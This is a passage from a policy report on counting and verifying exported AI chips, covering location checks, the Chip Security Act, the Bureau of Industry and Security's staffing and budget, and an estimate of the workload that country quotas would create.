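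Location checks are still useful when some chips don't respond. Suppose BIS has licensed 50,000 H100s for a country, and 46,000 respond from there during a month. BIS would know that about 728 million TPP was installed and working, which no other record can show so directly. It would also have a list of 4,000 chips to ask about, most of which might be in storage, under repair or cut off by a badly configured network. Avellar and Grunewald suggest running location checks continuously and following up with video or visits when something looks odd.

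A location check also doesn't identify a chip's owner or user. If a Kenyan company sells its servers to a neighboring company that has used up its own allowance, and the buyer leaves them in the same building, the replies stay the same. A data center in Johor could rent all its chips to a company from Shanghai and still pass every location check. For the quotas that depend on the owner, and for the November 2026 limit on remote access, a regulator would also need sales records and customer contracts.

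### Trials and Nvidia's software

Researchers have built a basic version of the technology for the H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald, but no published trial comes close to what a national count would need. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). Alphabet's use is encouraging evidence that the engineering can work, but weaker evidence that the technology can withstand cheating, because a company has no reason to falsify the location of its chips to itself.

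In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia's location method measures the communication delay between a chip and Nvidia's servers, and that it will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

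The software is optional, so smugglers won't install it. A regulator could make it a condition of a license, but would have to decide whether to rely on landmarks run by the seller. Nvidia knows its chips better than anyone, but it loses sales if it reports that a large customer's chips are in the wrong place. BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by running some landmarks itself and comparing the results.

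### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, but it had not become law as of early December 2026. It is one of three chip-security bills that might become part of the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott signaled support for a slate of bills to restrict chip sales to China, and committee members want those bills in the defense package (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico).

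The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a "destination of concern". The department can choose the mechanism, and the options vary widely in value. They include site inspections, company statements and signal timing. A company's statement about where its chips are is another self-report, so if the department accepted only that, the law would add little to the existing paperwork.

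Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill describes inspections as "periodic" and doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman is a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, but the objection is sound. An owner who knows the date can borrow chips for the day, and then the sampling arithmetic no longer applies. But the bill doesn't forbid surprise visits, so the department could fix this in its rules.

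The bill would not by itself give BIS a total for each country. It is meant to detect chips in prohibited places, so it might not reveal a move from Malaysia to Poland, whether lawful or unlawful. It also applies only to chips exported, reexported or transferred after the requirement starts, so the count would omit chips already abroad unless someone later reexported or transferred them.

The chip industry's main objection is that tracking may not be practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. According to Newsroom America, they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. Foster wants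 the bill to pass, so his recollection is not neutral, but Nvidia's own location software is hard to reconcile with "infeasible". "Untested" is fairer, at least for owners who try to cheat. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology support the bill, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, though they might gain customers from it.

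Opponents also worry that software that reports a chip's location might give hackers a way in, and that foreign buyers may fear Washington could one day use it to switch their chips off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that its text rules out reading it as a requirement for "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group also argues that the chip's owner would control the software, which would use the secure channels data centers already have for managing their chips.

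This is a better answer to the objection to the bill than to the buyers' fear. The bill would not require a kill switch, but a later law could, and IAPS itself listed remote shutdown and throttling among the features that location checks might make possible. A government deciding whether to build on American chips may well take that into account. The risk of hacking depends on how well the manufacturer writes the software, which outsiders could test if Nvidia published the code.

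The privacy objection is weaker for a single chip's reply than for a full set of replies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts the precision of signal timing at about 50 miles, which would seldom reveal a data center's address. A full set could show how many chips a company runs, roughly where, and when it adds more. BIS could ask for monthly totals by country and leave the individual replies with an independent operator unless there was a reason to investigate. For military and other sites that can't connect to the internet, the Action Fund points to on-site audits, which the bill allows instead.

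## What staff, money and data systems does the count require?

Keeping the running totals under the January 2025 rule would probably have taken 4 to 35 full-time staff, which is not many for a worldwide system. They would have reviewed license applications, added up TPP, matched certificates to buyers and worked out who owned those buyers. They would also have corrected the totals for chips that failed or moved, published each country's balance and inspected data centers abroad. BIS might still have struggled, because its licensing unit had hardly grown in a decade and its records were spread across systems that shared data poorly.

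### Licensing staff, inspectors and waiting times

According to GAO's audit *Export Controls* (2025), BIS had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024. Of these, 218 were in Export Administration, the unit that reviews license applications and writes regulations, and 247 were in Export Enforcement. About 9 percent of all BIS positions were vacant. Export Administration had gained one position since 2013, while the number of license applications BIS processed rose from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023.

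The number of applications has since fallen, but the wait has grown. The Bureau of Industry and Security processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025 and took 62 days on average, up from 60 in 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren gives the 2023 average as 38 days in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

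BIS calls its processing expeditious because the legal benchmark is 90 days, and it blames some of the delay on a 43-day government shutdown in late 2025. The shutdown cannot explain the 60 days in 2024. A shortage of positions can't fully explain the delay either, since BIS processed more applications in 2023 and did so faster. Warren cites reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, may have held up applications to review the documents personally. She also asked how many employees had left BIS since January 2025. The answer would help show how much of the delay comes from lost staff.

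Long license reviews would have made the country ledger less useful to buyers. If exporters applied for Poland's 790 million TPP at a steady rate over three years, applications for about 45 million TPP, or 2,800 H100s, would be under review at any time. The public dashboard would leave them out because BIS had not yet approved them. As the allocation ran low, a buyer could see 40 million TPP listed as available even though other applicants had already requested all of it.

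BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 54 before approving a license and the rest after shipment. The checks covered every kind of product BIS controls, not only chips. Officers at US embassies and consulates did about 88 percent of them. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that BIS had 25 enforcement officials abroad, which works out to about 65 of those checks each per year. An officer who already makes more than one check a week would find it hard to also inspect a data center, where the sample alone is 59 servers.

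The limit on how many chips can be sold to China had not tested this capacity much by the spring of 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in April that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

### What happened to the $450 million request?

The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. Congress had not approved the request by the end of November. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would provide the full amount, $215 million more than BIS received for 2026. The committee approved the bill by 32 votes to 28 in May. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026),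 a draft dated November 12, would provide $414.2 million.

Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on November 30 that the government was running on a stopgap law that expires on December 11. Trapnell expected another stopgap, which would generally keep agencies at their existing funding levels. That would leave BIS with roughly $235 million a year until Congress agrees on more.

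The two committees' figures are close enough to suggest that BIS will eventually get a large increase, but it has received less than expected before. Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) describes a House bill that would have given BIS the $303 million the administration wanted for fiscal year 2026. BIS ended up with $235 million. In March 2025 the White House withheld $20 million that Congress had already appropriated, about a tenth of the agency's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

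Even the full $450 million would do little to help with the count. Kessler's plan would spend $179 million of the increase on enforcement, raising enforcement positions from 299 to 669 and officials abroad from 25 to 65. Export Administration would get $11.7 million for 38 engineers and technical experts. These staff would determine whether exports needed licenses and serve as technical witnesses in criminal cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

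The extra officials abroad would help a great deal with checking the totals. If each made 65 visits a year, BIS could do more than 4,200 checks. But the officials would need to know how many chips each site should have, and the request includes few people to work that out.

Lutnick argues that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines. BIS counts $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. The argument is plausible for investigators, but penalties could be much lower in a year without a big case. One company, Cadence Design Systems, accounts for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. The argument doesn't apply to the officials who keep the ledger, because adding up TPP correctly doesn't bring in fines.

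### The estimate of 800 submissions

In the January 2025 rule, BIS estimated that the new requirements would add 800 submissions, few enough to fit within the paperwork totals the government had already approved. That would be less than 3 percent of the license applications BIS processed in 2025. Congress could learn little about staffing from the estimate, because the Paperwork Reduction Act, the law behind such estimates, mainly covers the time companies spend on forms, rather than the time officials spend reading them.

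The forecast of 800 is believable for license applications alone. It allows about seven for each country with an allocation, and BIS expected most buyers to use the small-quantity exception. But exporters and buyers would send far more than 800 submissions in total. If 89 small buyers each split their yearly allowance into nine shipments, the certificate copies alone would come to 801 emails.

The format of the reports would have slowed the work, because BIS relied on email for many of them and still used paper mail for some. An employee has to find the figures in each email or letter and type them into another system before anyone can add them up. If staff mistyped 1 percent of 20,000 shipments, 200 entries would be wrong, and one extra zero could make it appear that a buyer had used up its allowance. During a government shutdown, exporters could have kept shipping under the exception while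 their notices went unread.

### How much work would a quota create?

The estimate below is the author's unofficial calculation. In the low case, 500 small buyers receive two shipments each, exporters file 200 license applications, and BIS supervises 10 validated end users. In the high case, 5,000 small buyers receive four shipments each, exporters file 2,000 applications, and BIS supervises 50 validated end users.

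Two of the time estimates come from BIS's numbers. If each of the 218 licensing positions provides 1,700 hours a year, BIS has about 12 hours for each of its 30,500 applications. The same calculation for the 25 officials abroad gives 26 hours per inspection. Both figures are probably too high for a typical case, because these employees also do other work, but chip exports are harder than most cases. The other times are guesses. The estimate also assumes that BIS inspects 5 percent of small buyers and every validated end user once a year, and that 5 percent of shipments lead to a correction.

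| Task | Hours each | Number, low | Number, high | Hours, low | Hours, high |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Review license applications and add their TPP | 12 | 200 | 2,000 | 2,400 | 24,000 |
| Match notices and certificates to small buyers | 0.25 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Find out who owns each small buyer | 3 | 500 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Read validated end users' reports | 20 | 40 | 200 | 800 | 4,000 |
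| Correct for losses, returns and expired licenses | 2 | 50 | 1,000 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Publish balances each week | 2 | 52 | 52 | 104 | 104 |
| Inspect sites abroad | 26 | 35 | 300 | 910 | 7,800 |
| **Total** | | | | **6,064** | **57,904** |

The count would need fewer than four full-time employees in the low case and about 34 in the high case. Kessler's request for 38 licensing experts comes to about $308,000 per position. At that rate, the count would cost between $1.1 million and $10.5 million a year, at most about 4 percent of BIS's current budget.

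License reviews and ownership checks account for two thirds of the hours in the high case. Adding up the numbers takes almost no time once someone has entered them. Dropping the ownership checks would reduce the staff by about nine, but the regulator would lose its main defense against one person using thirty companies to claim thirty allowances.

The staffing estimate depends heavily on how often BIS inspects. Visiting every small buyer once a year in the high case would take 130,000 hours, or about 76 officials, three times the number now abroad. If chip licenses took three times as long as the average application, BIS would need another 28 people.

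The estimate also leaves out reviews by the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, the vetting of new validated end users, and questions from exporters. BIS answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal year 2025, when it had no quota to explain. The first year would have been the hardest, because BIS would have had to hire and train people while exporters were still learning the rules.

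### Separate systems and open recommendations

GAO found that BIS processes license applications in an unclassified internal system, then sends them to the other departments through a classified system run by the Department of Defense. BIS keeps background reports on foreign buyers on a separate classified website and sends some documents by classified email. Energy Department officials told GAO that they don't always know when a background report exists.

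BIS could have had all the evidence of quota-shifting without any one employee seeing it, because the records would have been in different places. Two applications from Kenya might have been in one system and a report that the buyers shared an owner in another. The small buyers' certificates would have been in an email inbox, and the export filings in the Automated Export System.

GAO also reported that Defense officials had identified seven licenses from which BIS removed conditions after the departments had agreed on them. BIS said it had removed conditions from five of these because the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made or did not apply to the sale. BIS's reasons may well be sound, but removing conditions matters for a count because BIS would have needed license conditions to make ordinary license holders report lost or relocated chips.

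GAO recommended that Commerce write a long-term workforce plan for BIS, give the other departments access to all relevant information, consult them before changing conditions, and agree with them on written guidance about conditions. Commerce accepted all four recommendations in 2025, but that December it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further. GAO still lists them as open.

Without a workforce plan from BIS, any request for more staff is hard to judge. BIS last assessed its whole workload in 2016. GAO asked how BIS had arrived at its more recent staffing numbers but did not receive the underlying model. BIS officials said that uncertain budgets discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead, which is understandable after 2025 and 2026. But BIS could measure now how long it takes to process a license or inspect a site, because that doesn't depend on what Congress decides.

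The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General has also criticized the inspections. Its *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) examined how BIS used end-use checks to detect violations of its controls on Russia and Belarus. The audit found weaknesses in transparency and accountability and made six recommendations for strengthening and modernizing the checks. BIS agreed with four. The Inspector General's office considered one of the other two already implemented and asked BIS to reconsider its position on the last.

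In June 2026, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) concluded that BIS had not done enough to enforce export controls for China and Hong Kong. The audit covered BIS's checks on goods after shipment, among other things. It did not test a count of chips in a country like Poland, where officials may find it easier to get into buildings than in China. But a quota would have relied on the same small group of inspectors.

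### One ledger, and software to read the documents

A single electronic ledger is the obvious remedy for scattered records. It could start with a web form where exporters enter the buyer, its ultimate parent, the TPP, the license or exception, and the shipping date. The software would convert chip models into TPP and warn an official when a new order would take a buyer or country over its limit. Exporters already apply for licenses online, so BIS would not need to persuade them to change how they work.

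Congress has considered a bill, H.R. 4920, that would have BIS replace its main computer systems with one environment that could also analyze outside trade data, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarizes legislation. The cost is hard to predict. BIS asked for $3.5 million in its 2025 budget request just to begin modernizing its systems, according to GAO, and large government software projects often cost more than planned. A form for chip shipments would cost much less, and BIS could build it first.

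A central ledger would tempt thieves and spies as much as a registry of chips would. A 2025 evaluation by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General is titled *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks*, which is good reason for caution. The current inbox is disorganized, but that does not make it safer. BIS could reduce the damage from a break-in by keeping data center addresses and customer lists out of the ledger.

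Avellar and Grunewald propose an online compliance platform where companies would upload documents for language models to review. If this halved the time spent matching notices and checking ownership, BIS would save 10,000 hours in the high case, or the work of about six employees. The savings might be larger for license applications, which come with contracts and technical descriptions that take a long time to read.

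But a form with a field for TPP would make some of this software unnecessary, because officials would not need a language model to find the figure in an exporter's emails. Automated review is more useful for comparing corporate filings or finding supposedly unrelated buyers that share a phone number. An honest company might lose a sale because of a false match, so an official should confirm any match before BIS refuses a shipment.

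### Private auditors and partner governments

Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even $450 million would close BIS's resource gap. They propose that BIS accredit private auditors to check exports, though no such accreditation system exists yet. If exporters paid for the audits, BIS could check more sites without asking Congress for more inspectors.

Audit costs would be proportionally higher for small purchases. At an assumed $300 an hour, a 26-hour audit costs $7,800, which is trivial for a company that buys 1,700 H100s for about $51 million but adds more than 3 percent to the price of a single $240,000 server. Auditing all 5,000 small buyers in the high case would cost $39 million a year, about a sixth of BIS's current budget. Auditors could instead choose small buyers at random and visit only the largest buyers every year.

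An auditor who depends on an exporter for future work also has a reason not to find problems. BIS could assign auditors itself, limit how long each one works for the same exporter, and repeat some of their inspections. If it used the high case's 250 inspections of small buyers to recheck audits, it could recheck one in twenty. The January 2026 rule on sales to China has similar safeguards for its testing laboratories.

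Private audits would not replace the ledger, because an auditor who checks one exporter can't see what a buyer has received from other exporters. Auditors also can't enter a foreign warehouse without the owner's permission, unless the owner agreed to inspections when it bought the chips.

Partner governments do have that power in their own countries. In its annual report, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes trade agreements that commit several countries to align with US export controls and coordinate on enforcement. If local officials made some of the visits, BIS would save on travel and might learn about problems sooner.

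The partner would still have to pay for the work, and a government that has spent years attracting data centers has little to gain from telling Washington that one of them has too many chips. BIS should therefore ask partners mainly for records they already collect, such as customs declarations and company registrations, and make some visits jointly. A partner might agree more readily if BIS offered something in return, such as faster licenses for companies whose records matched.

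### Were quotas too complicated to run?

Nvidia called the January 2025 rule a "regulatory morass" when it came out, and under the Trump administration, BIS's annual report describes it as "sprawling" and a "regulatory disaster". The industry complained about the rule's length and about the delays it would cause. A worldwide license requirement would have sent many ordinary sales through an agency that was already slow, and a customer in Warsaw might have bought from someone else while waiting.

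The delays since then make this complaint more convincing. Warren, who wants stricter enforcement, quotes a report that American companies "have lost business waiting for approvals". A supplier can plan around a known average wait of 62 days, but planning is much harder when the wait could be indefinite and the quota might fill up in the meantime.

A regulator doesn't have to watch every buyer equally closely. In the high case, 50 validated end users could eventually hold 253 billion TPP if each used its full limit in one country, while the 5,000 small buyers could receive 134.5 billion in a year. Supervising the validated companies would take about 21 hours per billion TPP, compared with about 212 for the small buyers, so an official could track about ten times as much computing power at validated companies in the same time. The TPP totals are limits, not forecasts, but the comparison shows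 why BIS wanted large buyers to seek validated status.

The supply chain also has far fewer sellers near the top. A handful of companies design most AI chips or build the servers, and Avellar and Grunewald name only three major distributors: TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. BIS could collect sales data from these companies and contact small buyers only when the data looked inconsistent. That would not solve the problem of resale, but BIS would have a good idea of how many chips the large sellers had shipped.

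Simpler licenses still involve paperwork. The November 2026 rule requires monthly reports on chips for exempt American companies in five countries. If 50 exporters each filed a separate report for each country every month, BIS would receive 3,000 a year, nearly four times the number it expected from the entire 2025 rule. At 15 minutes each, one employee could read them all in a few months, and software could do most of the reading if BIS chose a standard format now.

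Concentrating on large buyers takes staff time at the start, because BIS has to vet them. If each application for validated status took 200 hours, 50 companies would require 10,000 hours, or about six employees for a year. That is modest compared with the supervision it would save later. But if BIS delayed those applications, the companies would have to keep buying under ordinary licenses, and every order would add to the backlog and count against their country's allocation.
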